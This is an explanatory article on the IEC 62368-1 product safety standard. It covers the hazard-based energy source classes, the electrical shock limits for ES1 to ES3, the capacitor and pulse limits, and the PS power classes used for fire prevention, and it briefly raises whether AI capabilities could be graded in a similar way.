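# Energy source classes in the product safety standard IEC 62368-1, and whether AI capabilities could be graded the same way

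## How electronics safety came to be organised around energy

IEC 62368-1 is the international safety standard for audio, video, computing and communication equipment and office machines rated up to 600 volts. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide body of national committees, published the current fourth edition in May 2023. Independent certification bodies assess products against the standard, and the IEC does no certification itself. Countries adopt the standard on their own timetables.

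A designer who follows the standard first identifies energy sources, such as live conductors, hot surfaces, moving parts, bright light and loud sound. The designer then grades each source by what it could do to a person or to combustible material, and the grade determines how much protection is needed between them. Engineers call this hazard-based safety engineering, or HBSE. Committees wrote older safety standards mostly in response to accidents, adding a rule against a type of construction after it had hurt someone.

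If a manufacturer can make a product safe by grading the things in it that could cause harm, without foreseeing every way it might fail, the method should also work for products that nobody has built yet. That would interest people outside electronics, including the AI developers who now grade the dangerous capabilities of their models.

### Source, transfer, body

Hazard-based safety engineering (HBSE) starts from the premise that an injury occurs only when energy of sufficient magnitude and duration reaches a body part. Nute (2012), the technical officer of the IEC committee behind the standard, states this premise in the slides *Introduction to IEC 62368-1*. Engineers draw it as three boxes in a row: an energy source, a means of transfer and a body part. A technical brief from UL (2014), the American testing and certification company, presents this three-block model as one of the principles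 underlying the whole standard.

Electric shock shows why the middle box matters. Current flows through a person only when the body makes contact in two places, such as a hand on a live metal part and feet on the ground. A live part that nobody can touch is still an energy source, but its energy doesn't reach anyone. The energy can also come from the person, and IEC includes the case of a moving hand that strikes a sharp edge on the product.

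The model for safety keeps the energy source and the body part and puts a safeguard between them. A safeguard can weaken the energy, slow it, divert it, cut off its source, enclose the source, or put a barrier in front of the body part. The designer can also limit the source itself to a level that cannot hurt anyone, as the trade magazine Electronic Design points out. The same model covers fire, with combustible material in place of the body part. Electrical energy turns to heat in a resistance or an arc, the heat breaks the material down into gases, and the gases ignite.

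In Nute's slides, no injury occurs once a safeguard stands between the energy source and the body. The IEC defines a safeguard more cautiously, as something that reduces the likelihood of energy transfer, so a second safeguard may be needed behind the first.

The model is general because products contain only a few forms of energy. Energy enters from the mains, an external power supply or a battery, and the product turns it into heat, motion, light or sound. Some of these conversions are intended, such as the motion of a printer's parts, and others are by-products, such as the heat from its circuits. The IEC lists five kinds of energy that can do harm: electrical, thermal, chemical, kinetic and radiated. A new product may combine them in a new way, but it is unlikely to add a sixth. Nute makes the stronger claim that engineers can reduce any technology to forms of energy.

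His procedure follows from that. The designer identifies an energy source and asks whether it is hazardous. If it is, the designer works out how the energy could reach a body part, designs a safeguard to prevent that, and measures whether the safeguard works. If it does not, the designer tries again. The designer does not need to know the history of similar products or the particular chain of events that might release the energy. For example, insulation has to hold whether it is threatened by age, heat or a fall from a desk.

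### What the three classes mean

IEC 62368-1 uses three classes, with one boundary at pain and another at injury, although two classes, hazardous and harmless, would be enough to run this loop.

| Energy source | Effect on the body | Effect on combustible material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class 1 | A person may feel it, but it does not hurt | Ignition unlikely |
| Class 2 | It hurts but does not injure | Ignition possible; the fire grows and spreads only to a limited extent |
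| Class 3 | It injures | Ignition likely; the fire grows and spreads rapidly |

The standard's coloured figures show class 1 in green, class 2 in yellow and class 3 in red. Letters before the number show the kind of energy: ES for electrical sources, PS for power sources that could start a fire, TS for thermal, MS for mechanical and RS for radiation. ES3, for example, means an electrical source that can cause injury.

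Of the two right-hand columns, the one for the body ranks outcomes by severity, while the one for fire combines the chance of ignition with the extent of the fire that follows. They share the same class numbers because each number leads to the same kind of decision about protection. A class 2 fire source is therefore not necessarily as dangerous as a class 2 shock source.

Nute argues on a slide that a limit worked out once holds for every product because "body susceptibility does not vary with products". A current that can stop a heart can do so whether it comes from a printer or a television. A committee can therefore set limits by studying the body rather than each product. Most of the case for HBSE depends on this point. It seems to me a good one for electricity and heat, because the evidence concerns human physiology and does not go out of date when a new device appears.

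The threshold for pain or injury varies from person to person. The IEC acknowledges that for some energy sources it is lower for lighter people, and that age, health, emotional state, drugs and the condition of the skin also matter. Duration matters too. Very hot skin suffers pain or injury within a second, while moderately warm skin may take several hours. Some chemical or physiological effects appear only days or years after exposure. No single physical constant marks the start of injury, so whoever sets a limit has to decide how much of this variation it should cover.

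According to the same passage, IEC derives the classes from body responses only for electrical and thermal sources. For mechanical energy, radiation and the ignition of materials, it relies on experience and existing basic safety standards. The older standards also relied on experience, so the new standard differs from them less sharply than the three-block drawing suggests.

### Normal, abnormal and single fault conditions

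The level of an energy source depends on operating conditions. A power supply may run warm in ordinary use, hot when somebody covers its vents and hotter still when a part inside it fails. A class therefore means little unless one knows which conditions it applies to, and the third edition of the standard (IEC, 2018) defines three sets of conditions.

Normal operating conditions represent as closely as possible the range of use one can reasonably expect. Unless a clause specifies otherwise, tests use the most severe conditions within that range.

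Abnormal operating conditions are temporary departures from normal use, such as a blocked vent, in which the equipment itself has no fault. A person or the equipment can cause such a condition, and it may cause a component or safeguard to fail. These conditions include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

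A single fault condition is normal use with one component, device or safeguard broken. The definition excludes the failure of a reinforced safeguard, which is a single barrier that IEC accepts as equivalent to two.

A source is class 3 if its level exceeds the class 2 limits under any of the three conditions. It is class 2 if it exceeds the class 1 limits but never the class 2 limits. A class 1 source must stay within the class 1 limits in normal use and under abnormal conditions that break nothing. A single fault may, however, take it above those limits, as long as it stays within the class 2 limits. This allowance follows from IEC's general principle that ordinary users should not be exposed to a painful source while the equipment is intact, or to an injurious one after a single failure.

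IEC 62368-1 also lets a manufacturer declare a source to be in a higher class than its measured level requires, but has no provision for declaring a lower one. A manufacturer that plans to give a part full protection anyway therefore doesn't have to settle its exact level. The standard also fixes the class of two conductors, always treating the neutral wire of the mains as class 3 and the protective earth wire as class 1.

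These definitions limit what grading can guarantee. Somebody has to choose which component to break in a single fault test and which abnormal conditions to try, and IEC sets these out in an annex. The definitions don't cover two independent faults at once, or malice. The standard allows for predictable carelessness, but IEC assumes throughout that nobody will deliberately create a situation that could cause pain or injury.

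### From incidents to energy

Before IEC 62368-1, IEC 60950-1 covered computers and other information technology equipment, and IEC 60065 covered audio and video equipment. Nute calls the older kind of standard "incident-based". He describes its rules as bad experiences turned into requirements. They collect past safety measures, allow a limited set of constructions, and apply to particular products. He complains that such a standard can only react. A new technology has no accident record, and an inventor with a safe but unfamiliar design finds no rule that permits it.

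That description comes from an advocate of the new approach, and it omits some merits of the older one. An inspector can check a named construction quickly, and a rule written after an accident addresses a problem known to occur in practice. Nute lists field data among the foundations of the new standard but gives no injury figures to show that products designed under it are safer.

The alternative came out of industry. According to the biography at the end of his slides, Nute co-developed HBSE while he was a product safety engineer at Hewlett-Packard in Vancouver, Washington. Hewlett-Packard and Agilent owned the HBSE course, which UL later taught under licence, so UL appears to have spread the method rather than invented it. In 1994 Nute moved to Hewlett-Packard in Barcelona and joined a technical committee of Ecma, the European computer manufacturers' association. The committee put the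 ideas into a draft safety standard, ECMA-287, and then handed it to IEC's Technical Committee 108. The dates suggest that the method goes back to the early 1990s or before. This is Nute's account of his own work, and his slides call the course "world-famous", so it may not divide the credit accurately.

The trade magazine Power Systems Design is a second source for the later steps. It dates the first edition of ECMA-287 to 1999 and the second to December 2002, and reports that IEC's Hazard Based Development Team used the final draft of the second edition as its master reference. ECMA-287 already contained the central idea, since it defined a hazard as an energy source that exceeds what the human body can take without harm.

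IEC published the first edition of IEC 62368-1 in 2010. Nute insists that it was no simple merger of the two older standards, and one familiar protection, the earthed metal case, helps to show what changed. In the older manner, a rule would prescribe the build: insulate the mains wiring and connect the case to earth. The third edition keeps the build and describes it by its function. IEC defines such equipment as having insulation that acts as the basic safeguard, the first barrier, and an earth connection that acts as the supplementary safeguard, the one that works if the first fails. (IEC calls this "class I equipment". The Roman numeral is an older label and has nothing to do with energy class 1.)

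Because the rewording makes clear what the earth connection is for, a designer can use something else that serves the same purpose. The supplementary safeguard against an injurious electrical source may be an earthed barrier, a further layer of insulation, or, as IEC puts it, "other construction that performs the same function". The third edition sets an equally broad requirement for the equipment as a whole, which is that "accessible parts shall not cause an injury", whatever the design.

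IEC requires technologies that the standard does not cover to have safeguards at least as strong as those it generally provides, and to follow its principles. This clause comes closest to turning the promise of HBSE into a rule, because a manufacturer can apply it to a device that the committee never imagined. But IEC also asks that the committee be told promptly when a new situation needs more detailed requirements, so it evidently expects that the principles will sometimes not be enough.

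Industry took a long time to change over. Nute reported in 2012 that the committee recommended waiting at least five years after publication before the new standard took effect. He warned that the committee could not guarantee that national authorities would keep to one date, and he thought some large customers might ask for the new standard sooner. A second edition followed in 2014 and a third in 2018. IEC still accepted components that met either of the old standards, provided they were checked for suitability in the product. It planned to remove this allowance at the next revision, subject to a vote. By 2023 both old standards had been dropped from the list of documents needed to apply IEC 62368-1, although an annex still compares their terms with the new ones. CUI, a maker of power supplies, describes the new standard as superseding both and notes that the United States and the European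 Union aligned their dates for the change. Europe publishes its own version, and CENELEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2024) replaced the European edition of 2020.

Nute claims that stability is one benefit of a hazard-based standard. The 2023 revision supports him on the principles, since it left the model of injury unchanged. In the table of the three classes, the only change that IEC marked was replacing the third edition's "may" with "can". The significant technical changes were new requirements for external circuits and revised requirements for openings in fire enclosures, liquid-filled components and battery charging. Rules about particular parts thus kept changing with the technology, much as they would have under the old standards.

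IEC also gives the reasons behind the rules in a companion report, TR 62368-2. Its second edition, IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2015), updated a 2011 report, and the fourth, IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025), explains the 2023 standard. The report is not binding, and the standard prevails where the two conflict. But knowing why a limit exists can help engineers judge whether a new design respects it and help committees judge whether to relax it.

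Some specialists have since concluded that the energy-based approach should be combined with other disciplines. In Compliance's *Applied Safety Science and Engineering Techniques (ASSET™)* describes a UL scheme that combines HBSE with risk management, reliability engineering, functional safety and human factors. In Compliance's *Developing the Dynamic Hazard-Based Safety Engineering by Introducing the Control-Oriented Model* (2025), a reprint of a prize-winning 2024 symposium paper, adds a model of control to HBSE. Functional safety concerns whether protective electronics and software work as they should when someone depends on them. IEC 62368-1 leaves functional safety to other standards, except for machines large enough for a person to reach or climb into.

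## The three electrical classes and their limits

Electric shock is one of the two hazards for which IEC based its classes on how the body responds. A tester classes a source as ES1, ES2 or ES3 by comparing the voltage and current it can deliver with two pairs of limits. The tester has to class every conductive part, whether or not it carries current, both with respect to earth and with respect to any other part that a person could touch at the same time. Suppose one terminal sits 40 volts above earth and its neighbour 40 volts below. Each meets the ES1 voltage limit with respect to earth, but a person who touches both is exposed to 80 volts, which exceeds the limit.

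### Which limit applies under which conditions

An ES1 source keeps its voltage or current within the ES1 limits in normal use, under abnormal conditions such as a blocked vent, and after the failure of any component or insulation that does not serve as a safeguard. It may exceed those limits only when a basic or supplementary safeguard fails, and it must then stay within the ES2 limits.

In an ES2 source, both the voltage and the current exceed the ES1 limits, but one of them stays within its ES2 limit in normal use, under abnormal conditions and after any single fault. An ES3 source exceeds both ES2 limits.

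This is stricter than IEC's general definition of class 1, which allows a source to reach the class 2 limits after any single fault. For example, a circuit might normally run at 20 volts and be able to supply plenty of current. If the failure of an ordinary voltage regulator can raise it to 70 volts, the circuit is ES2, even if the regulator never fails. If only the failure of a safeguard can raise it that high, the circuit is still ES1. The rule is stricter still for a touchable ES1 circuit powered by an ES2 or ES3 circuit, as the output of a power supply often is. A fault in the circuitry between the two must not raise the touchable circuit above the ES1 limits.

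The forerunner standard, ECMA-287, was more lenient. Its second edition, *Safety of electronic equipment* (Ecma International, 2002), allowed an ES1 source to rise to the ES2 limits under any abnormal condition, a term that covered blocked vents and overloads as well as broken parts.

### The limits for steady sources

IEC treats a voltage or current as steady once it has lasted two seconds. The 2018 edition has these limits, with *f* standing for the frequency in kilohertz (kHz), or thousands of cycles per second:

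| Supply | ES1 voltage | ES1 current | ES2 voltage | ES2 current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct current | 60 V | 2 mA | 120 V | 25 mA |
| Alternating, up to 1 kHz | 30 V | 0.5 mA | 50 V | 5 mA |
| Alternating, 1 to 100 kHz | 30 + 0.4*f* V | 0.5*f* mA | 50 + 0.9*f* V | 5 + 0.95*f* mA |
| Alternating, above 100 kHz | 70 V | 50 mA | 140 V | 100 mA |

The alternating values are root mean square (RMS) values, each equal to the steady voltage or current that would produce the same heat. The peak of a sine wave is about 1.41 times its RMS value, so 30 volts RMS has a peak of 42.4 volts. For any other waveform, the tester has to use the peak limits.

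The limits rise with frequency because nerves and muscles respond less to rapidly alternating current. At 50 kHz, for example, the ES1 limits are 50 volts or 25 milliamperes, and the ES2 limits are 95 volts or 52.5 milliamperes. The current formulas above 1 kHz apply only to pure sine waves. For other waves, the tester uses a measuring circuit that gives less weight to higher-frequency current, and compares the reading with the low-frequency limits.

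A current that alternates too fast to stimulate a nerve can still burn the skin. IEC cites a 2008 analysis by Peter Perkins, who worked out the frequency at which the burn becomes the greater danger. Above 22 kHz for ES1 and 36 kHz for ES2, the touchable area must therefore be no larger than one square centimetre, about the size of a fingertip. IEC assumes that contact lasts less than a second and wants the person to always be able to let go.

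Some circuits carry direct and alternating voltage together, such as a supply with ripple on its output. Each component then uses up a share of a single allowance. For ES1, up to 1 kHz, the rule is:

DC voltage / 60 + AC voltage / 30 ≤ 1

A 40-volt direct-current supply with 15 volts of ripple fails because its sum is 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17, although each component alone would pass. Cutting the ripple to 9 volts lowers the sum to 0.97, and the supply passes. The rule for current has the same form, with divisors of 2 and 0.5 milliamperes. IEC gives the ES2 limits for mixed supplies as graphs.

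IEC kept all four of Ecma's limits for direct current. For alternating current, it kept the ES1 limit of 0.5 milliamperes but halved the ES2 limit from 10 milliamperes to 5. Above 100 kHz, it lowered the ES2 current limit from 140 milliamperes to 100 and raised the voltage limits from 50 to 70 volts for ES1 and from 120 to 140 volts for ES2. The most likely reason for the halved limit is newer data, since Ecma finished its work in 2002 and IEC drew on a 2005 edition of the reference work on electric current and the body.

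### Why either limit is enough

A source meets a limit if either its voltage or its current is low enough, regardless of the other. Either is enough because the current through a person equals the source's voltage divided by the sum of the source's internal resistance and the body's resistance. At a low voltage, the body's resistance keeps the current small. If the source's internal resistance is very high, the current stays small whatever the body's resistance is.

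A 10,000-volt DC supply with a 100-megohm resistor in series with its output can drive only 100 microamperes (10,000 V / 100,000,000 Ω), even into a short circuit. This is a twentieth of the ES1 limit of 2 milliamperes, so the source is ES1 by current. If a person with a resistance of 2,000 ohms touches the output, almost all the voltage drops across the resistor and only about 0.2 volts remains across the person. With a 5-megohm resistor, the short-circuit current would reach the ES1 limit, and with a 400,000-ohm resistor it would reach the ES2 limit.

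The designer still has to consider what happens if the resistor fails. If it short-circuits, it no longer limits the current, and the source may become ES3. With two 50-megohm resistors in series, a short circuit in one raises the current only from 0.1 to 0.2 milliamperes.

Such a source is also easy to measure wrongly. A common voltmeter has a resistance of about 10 megohms, so across this output it would show roughly 900 volts instead of 10,000. IEC requires a meter with negligible influence on the reading.

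A car battery, by contrast, supplies only 12 volts, so it is ES1, although it can drive hundreds of amperes through a piece of metal. The older standard for computers treated any source able to deliver 240 volt-amperes as an energy hazard, and a 12-volt supply reaches that limit at 20 amperes. IEC could not establish where the limit came from. It may have started as one manufacturer's specification for the exposed power bars of 1960s mainframes, when people worried that service staff would bridge the bars with a metal part.

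IEC's committee dropped the rule because it had decided to keep old requirements only where safety science justified them, and it found no proven basis for this one. Advocates of hazard-based engineering had promised this kind of pruning. The value also looked arbitrary, and testers had trouble applying it consistently to crowded circuit boards. But a spanner across a high-current supply can still get dangerously hot. The ES classes do not cover that danger, so IEC relies on other limits, including limits on stored charge and on the power of some outputs.

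### What the limits assume about the body

IEC took the current limits from IEC 60479-1, a reference work on the effects of current on people. It divides combinations of current and duration into four zones, and IEC matched the electrical classes to them:

| Zone | Usual effect | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: up to 0.5 mA AC or 2 mA DC | The person may feel it; usually no startle | ES1 |
| 2: up to the threshold of letting go | Muscles contract involuntarily; usually no harm | ES2 |
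| 3: above that threshold | Strong contractions, difficulty breathing, reversible disturbance of the heart; usually no organic damage | ES3 |
| 4: above the threshold of ventricular fibrillation | The heart or breathing may stop; burns | ES3 |

Ventricular fibrillation is an uncoordinated quivering of the heart that stops it pumping blood. Within zone 4, the probability of fibrillation rises from a few per cent to more than half as the current or the duration increases.

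The boundaries do not quite match the words "pain" and "injury" in the general definition of the classes. ES1 ends roughly where a current starts to make people jump, and ES2 ends where they may be unable to let go. Much of zone 3 would cause no lasting damage, but IEC puts all of it in ES3. This adds a margin to the upper boundary, which is sensible because a person who cannot let go keeps receiving the current. IEC also states that injuries become continuously more serious as more energy is transferred, so the class boundaries are chosen points on a continuous scale.

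The zones describe what usually happens to people, but some people are more vulnerable. UL Japan (2014) calls ES1 safe for everyone to touch, including children, but warns that ES2 could cause muscle tetanus in children, a sustained contraction that can stop them from letting go. Describing class 2 as painful but harmless therefore understates the risk to children. Denmark wants a warning on equipment when the current through a person who touches it could exceed 3.5 milliamperes AC or 10 milliamperes DC, though both values are well within ES2.

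The risk of fibrillation also depends on the current's path through the body. IEC's chart for alternating current covers frequencies of 15 to 100 hertz and a path from the left hand to the feet, so other paths need a correction factor.

Ecma International derived the voltage limits from IEC 61201, a guide to voltages that people can safely touch. The limits are for dry conditions and a contact area of up to 8,000 square millimetres, which Ecma regarded as the largest area of a human hand. Ecma also assumed that the body is connected to earth. It treated the body's impedance (its total opposition to current) as infinite for ES1, equal to that of a standard measuring circuit for ES3, and somewhere in between for ES2.

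Treating the body's impedance as infinite is a simplification. For direct current, IEC lets a tester use a 2,000-ohm resistor to measure the current that a source would drive through a person. Sixty volts across that resistor drives 30 milliamperes, which is fifteen times the ES1 current limit and also above the ES2 limit. A 60-volt source is still ES1 because it meets the voltage limit. The body would need a resistance of 30,000 ohms to hold the current to the ES1 limit of 2 milliamperes at 60 volts. The voltage and current limits are therefore different thresholds, and the voltage limit relies on dry skin and a light or brief touch.

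Other standards state that condition explicitly. According to a comparison by IEEE 802, the committee behind the Ethernet standards, IEC 61140 allows 60 volts only in dry places without large areas of contact and 15 volts everywhere else. For bare parts that an ordinary person can touch outdoors, IEC similarly halves the ES1 voltage limits to 30 volts for direct current and 15 volts for alternating current. Even after a safeguard fails, those parts may not exceed the full ES1 voltage limits.

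This qualifies Nute's argument that one limit can serve every product because the body does not vary between products. The contact does vary, because a product's use affects whether the hand that touches it is wet. The IEC adds a special rule for outdoor use.

IEC's basis for the limits appears unchanged in the latest edition. The 2025 report explaining that basis keeps the same electric current zones, which IEC now takes from the 2018 edition of IEC 60479-1, and the same tables of capacitance limits and body resistance.

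### Charged capacitors and single pulses

A capacitor can deliver a shock only until its charge runs out, so the standard allows higher voltages for smaller capacitances. At 300 nanofarads (nF) and above, the limits are the same as for a steady direct-current supply, 60 volts for ES1 and 120 volts for ES2. At 8 nF they are 500 and 1,000 volts, and at 0.4 nF they are 10,000 and 20,000 volts.

At these higher voltages, the charge a capacitor may hold, which is its capacitance multiplied by its voltage, hardly changes. The limit is 4 microcoulombs for ES1 from 500 volts upwards and 8 microcoulombs for ES2 from 1,000 volts upwards. The 10,000-volt supply described earlier is therefore ES1 only if the capacitance at its output is no more than 0.4 nF, however large its series resistor.

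Power supplies often have a capacitor across the mains input to suppress interference. When somebody unplugs the supply, the capacitor can leave the plug's pins charged to 325 volts, the peak of a 230-volt supply. Suppose the capacitor is rated at 100 nF with a tolerance of 20 per cent. The standard requires the tester to add the tolerance to the rated value, which gives 120 nF. The nearest ES2 limits in the table are 200 volts at 91 nF and 150 volts at 170 nF, and interpolating linearly between them gives a limit of about 182 volts. The capacitor is classed as ES3 because 325 volts exceeds that limit.

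A one-megohm resistor across the capacitor can drain it below the ES1 limit of about 91 volts in roughly 0.15 seconds. But if the resistor breaks, the charge stays on the pins. IEC treats such a capacitor and resistor together as a double safeguard, which has to meet the ES1 limits in normal operation and the ES2 limits after a single fault. The 100 nF capacitor fails this test. A 33 nF capacitor with a 10 per cent tolerance has an ES2 limit of about 336 volts, so it just passes, but it would fail on a 240-volt supply, where the peak is 339 volts.

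Ecma International and IEC both took their ES2 capacitor limits from IEC 61201. To set the ES1 limits, Ecma halved the capacitance allowed at a given voltage, while IEC halved the voltage allowed at a given capacitance. At 200 volts, Ecma allowed 45.5 nF in ES1 and IEC allows 28 nF. From 1,000 volts upwards the two methods agree, because the limit there is a fixed charge and halving either quantity halves the charge. Ecma evidently printed its halved capacitances under a heading for volts, so a literal reading of its table would restrict the smallest capacitors to a fraction of a volt.

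The ES2 limits for single pulses fall as the pulse gets longer. IEC allows 196 volts or 200 milliamperes for 10 milliseconds, and 129 volts or 81 milliamperes for 100 milliseconds. The current limit falls to its steady value of 25 milliamperes at two seconds. The ES1 limits stay at 60 volts or 2 milliamperes for all pulse lengths.

A 160-volt pulse that lasts 35 milliseconds is within ES2. The ES2 voltage limit is 178 volts at 20 milliseconds and 150 volts at 50, so halfway between them it is 164 volts. If the same pulse lasted 100 milliseconds, it would exceed the voltage limit, and the source would stay in ES2 only if it could deliver no more than 81 milliamperes. If the pulse came once a second, the tester would have to apply the steady limits, because IEC treats pulses less than three seconds apart as repetitive.

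IEC calculated the pulse limits from the direct-current zones and other data in IEC 60479-1. Dividing the voltage limit by the current limit at each duration gives an implied body resistance of about 980 ohms at 196 volts and about 1,900 ohms at 120 volts, which is consistent with body resistance falling as voltage rises. These values also suggest that a person holding a steady 120-volt source could receive far more than 25 milliamperes, so the mismatch between the voltage and current limits extends beyond ES1.

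IEC applies the 10-millisecond limit to all shorter pulses instead of relaxing it, which is simpler and errs on the side of caution. BSI's *Effects of current on human beings and livestock*, the British publication of a companion to IEC 60479-1, has finer data for impulses from 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, including capacitor discharges.

### Declaring a source class 3

This testing can take a lot of work. If a person can reach ten terminals at once, the tester has to make ten comparisons with earth and 45 between pairs of terminals, and consider faults and abnormal conditions for each. A manufacturer may avoid much of this work by declaring a source class 3. Kinno's *General Energy Source Classifications* (2010) includes such declarations in its definition of the class. Ecma already allowed them in 2002 for any conductive part, "without measurement or evaluation".

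A manufacturer can safely declare a source class 3 without measuring it, because class 3 is the highest class and a measurement could only justify less protection. A tester who measures badly, by contrast, may put a dangerous source in ES1. The ringing signal of an analogue telephone line does not have to be measured to determine its class either. IEC 62368-1 classifies it as ES2 if it meets the definition in an annex, just as it sets the class of the neutral and earth wires.

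A source declared as class 3 must have every safeguard that IEC 62368-1 requires for that class. Protecting an ordinary user generally takes two safeguards, while a class 1 source needs none. The extra safeguards take up space and add cost, and the designer also has to separate the declared circuit from any circuit that people can touch.

A declaration therefore suits the inside of a sealed power supply, where the mains is ES3 anyway and one enclosure can protect people from everything in it. For the bare metal shell of a connector that users handle every day, the designer has to measure the source and show that it is ES1, because ordinary people aren't allowed access to bare ES3 parts.

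## Power classes and the prevention of fire

A circuit that is safe to touch can still start a fire. A 12-volt supply is ES1, but it can drive enough current through a faulty component to set the component's plastic case alight. By contrast, a 150-volt direct-current circuit limited to 50 milliamperes is ES3 because it exceeds both ES2 limits, but it delivers at most 7.5 watts, which IEC considers too little to ignite anything. A tester therefore gives a circuit two classes, an ES class for what it could do to a person and a PS class for the heat it could produce in a faulty part.

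The PS classes depend on power, the rate at which a circuit delivers energy, because a faulty part turns that energy into heat. Heated plastic gives off gases that a spark or flame can light once they reach their ignition temperature. At a higher temperature, called the spontaneous ignition temperature, the gases catch fire without a spark or flame.

### The three power classes

The limits below come from the 2018 edition, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Audio / Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment Part 1 Safety Requirements* (2020). The last column gives the equivalent current for a 5-volt circuit.

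| Class | Power available to the circuit | Current at 5 V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PS1 | Up to 15 W, measured after 3 seconds | Up to 3 A |
| PS2 | Above the PS1 limit, up to 100 W, measured after 5 seconds | Above 3 A, up to 20 A |
| PS3 | Above the PS2 limit, or not classified | Above 20 A |

The delays let a circuit deliver a brief surge, for instance when a motor starts, without moving into a higher class. IEC gives no limit for the first three seconds. Ecma International was stricter in 2002 and capped a PS1 source at 100 watts for the first second and 15 watts after that.

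Whether 15 watts can ignite something depends on how small the heated part is and how easily it loses heat. IEC nevertheless assumes that no PS1 circuit can heat materials to their ignition temperature, and requires no supplementary safeguard for one. The 15-watt limit is best read as a working rule drawn from experience.

A fault in either the supply or the circuit it feeds can raise the power, so the tester checks both. With the supply working normally, the tester connects a variable resistor to its output and adjusts the resistor until it draws the most power. The tester then reconnects the normal load and short-circuits or disconnects one relevant component in the supply at a time to find the fault that sends the most power to the load.

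The variable resistor is necessary because a short circuit does not receive the most power from the supply. Suppose a 12-volt supply has an internal resistance of 1 ohm. A short circuit draws 12 amperes, but the output voltage falls to zero and all the heat is produced inside the supply. A 1-ohm load draws 6 amperes at 6 volts, which is 36 watts, so the circuit is PS2.

If a fuse blows during the test, the tester repeats the measurement at 125 per cent of the fuse's current rating. On a steady 12-volt supply, a 1-ampere fuse gives 12 V × 1.25 A = 15 W, which is just within PS1, while a 2-ampere fuse gives 30 W, which is PS2. If an electronic limiter cuts in, the tester measures just below the current that triggers it. A manufacturer can also skip the measurements and treat the source as PS3, much as it can declare a source ES3.

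### Where a fire could start

In a PS2 or PS3 circuit, the designer looks for places where a fire could start, which IEC calls potential ignition sources. IEC assumes PS1 circuits have none, because they have so little power.

An arcing potential ignition source is a switch, connector, joint or conductor where current could jump a gap as the connection opens. It qualifies only if the voltage across the open gap, measured after three seconds, exceeds 50 volts (the peak value for alternating current) and that voltage multiplied by the RMS current exceeds 15. On a 230-volt supply, which peaks at 325 volts, a current of about 46 milliamperes is enough, so most mains switches qualify. A 48-volt direct-current connector never qualifies, however much current it carries.

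The IEC exempts connections that are unlikely to open, such as machine-made crimps, rivets with added solder, and solder holes with metal-plated walls. Two connections in parallel are also exempt if either can carry the full power alone. These exemptions are based on how particular joints fail, which is the kind of knowledge the older standards collected.

A resistive potential ignition source is a part that dissipates more than 15 watts of heat, either after 30 seconds of normal operation or 30 seconds after a single fault.

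A regulator or similar device may have cut the power by the time the tester takes that reading. For circuits with such protection, IEC therefore adds a limit of 100 watts from 3 to 30 seconds after the fault. Without this limit, a part could take several hundred watts for 20 seconds and still pass.

### Temperature limits in ordinary use

Nothing may ignite in normal use or under abnormal conditions such as a blocked vent, whatever the circuit's class. Every part must also stay below 90 per cent of its spontaneous ignition temperature in degrees Celsius, so a plastic that ignites by itself at 400 °C must stay below 360 °C. If the ignition temperature is unknown, the limit is 300 °C. The tester runs the equipment until its temperatures stop changing.

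These limits are the basic safeguard against fire. Supplementary safeguards cover what happens after a component fails. For each circuit in a product, the manufacturer can either show that a fault will not start a lasting fire, or accept that something may burn and control how far the fire spreads.

### Preventing ignition after a fault

A manufacturer can use the prevention strategy for any circuit with up to 4,000 watts of steady power available. IEC assumes that equipment with an ordinary plug meets this limit. For equipment with an industrial plug or a permanent connection, the manufacturer multiplies the mains voltage by the rating of the building's fuse or circuit breaker. A 230-volt supply qualifies with a 16-ampere breaker (3,680 watts) but not with a 20-ampere one (4,600 watts).

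A PS1 circuit needs nothing further. For a PS2 or PS3 circuit, the designer first separates each potential ignition source from the outside of the product, assuming that combustible material covers the outer surface. Motors, transformers, protective devices and parts connected to the mains must meet their own requirements.

The tester then introduces the faults that could cause ignition, one at a time, and watches the temperatures until they settle. No part may keep burning. If a conductor burns through during the test, the tester bridges the gap and continues, so an accidental break doesn't count as protection. If in doubt, the tester repeats the test twice with new components.

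Fuses need particular care because a fault may draw too little current to blow them. One option is to replace the fuse with a short circuit and measure the fault current. If the current stays below 2.1 times the fuse's rating (4.2 amperes for a 2-ampere fuse), the tester lets the equipment heat up fully, as if the fuse would never blow.

Ecma International's rule for this fire-prevention strategy was that no part should ignite. IEC's rule is that no part should have "sustained flaming", which allows a brief flame.

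### Letting a part burn and containing the fire

The other strategy allows ignition, but the manufacturer keeps fuel away from the fire and, for the most powerful circuits, adds an enclosure to contain it.

Much of this depends on the plastics. Laboratories rate them by setting fire to a test strip and timing how long it burns. V-0 is the best of three common ratings for vertical strips, V-1 allows a longer burn, and V-2 also allows burning drips.

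In a PS2 circuit, any printed board or wire that could be an ignition source must be flame-resistant, with V-1 as the usual rating for boards. Motors and transformers have requirements of their own. For every other component, the designer can choose from a list of options:

- mount it on V-1 material, or make it of V-2 material;
- keep it below 1,750 cubic millimetres, about the size of a 12-millimetre cube, or below 4 grams of combustible material;
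- separate it from ignition sources by distance or a fire barrier;
- seal it in a non-combustible enclosure of up to 60 litres without vents;
- use a part that meets the flammability rules or tests for its type;
- show that it does not ignite when the tester introduces faults.

A PS3 circuit has to meet these requirements too. Its connectors and other parts that might arc need flame-resistant material or an accepted equivalent, and the circuit needs a fire enclosure. The enclosure may be the product's outer case or a box inside it. Metal, glass and ceramic always qualify. V-1 plastic qualifies up to 4,000 watts, although Ecma International had asked for V-0. Above 4,000 watts, plastic needs a higher rating or has to pass a more demanding test.

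A combustible enclosure must normally be at least 13 millimetres from an arcing source and 5 millimetres from a resistive one. It may be closer if the material there is rated V-0 or passes a test with a small flame. Without a test, openings in the enclosure may measure up to 5 millimetres across directly above an ignition source in a PS3 circuit, but only 3 millimetres directly below it, presumably because burning plastic drips. Slots up to 1 millimetre wide can be any length. Fixed equipment that stands on the floor needs no bottom if it carries a warning to install it only on concrete or another surface that cannot burn.

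| Class | Preventing ignition | Controlling the spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PS1 | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| PS2 | Separation, suitable components and fault tests | Flame-resistant materials, small parts or separation |
| PS3, up to 4,000 W | As for PS2 | As for PS2, plus rules for parts that arc and a fire enclosure |
| PS3, above 4,000 W | Not available | As above, with a stronger enclosure material |

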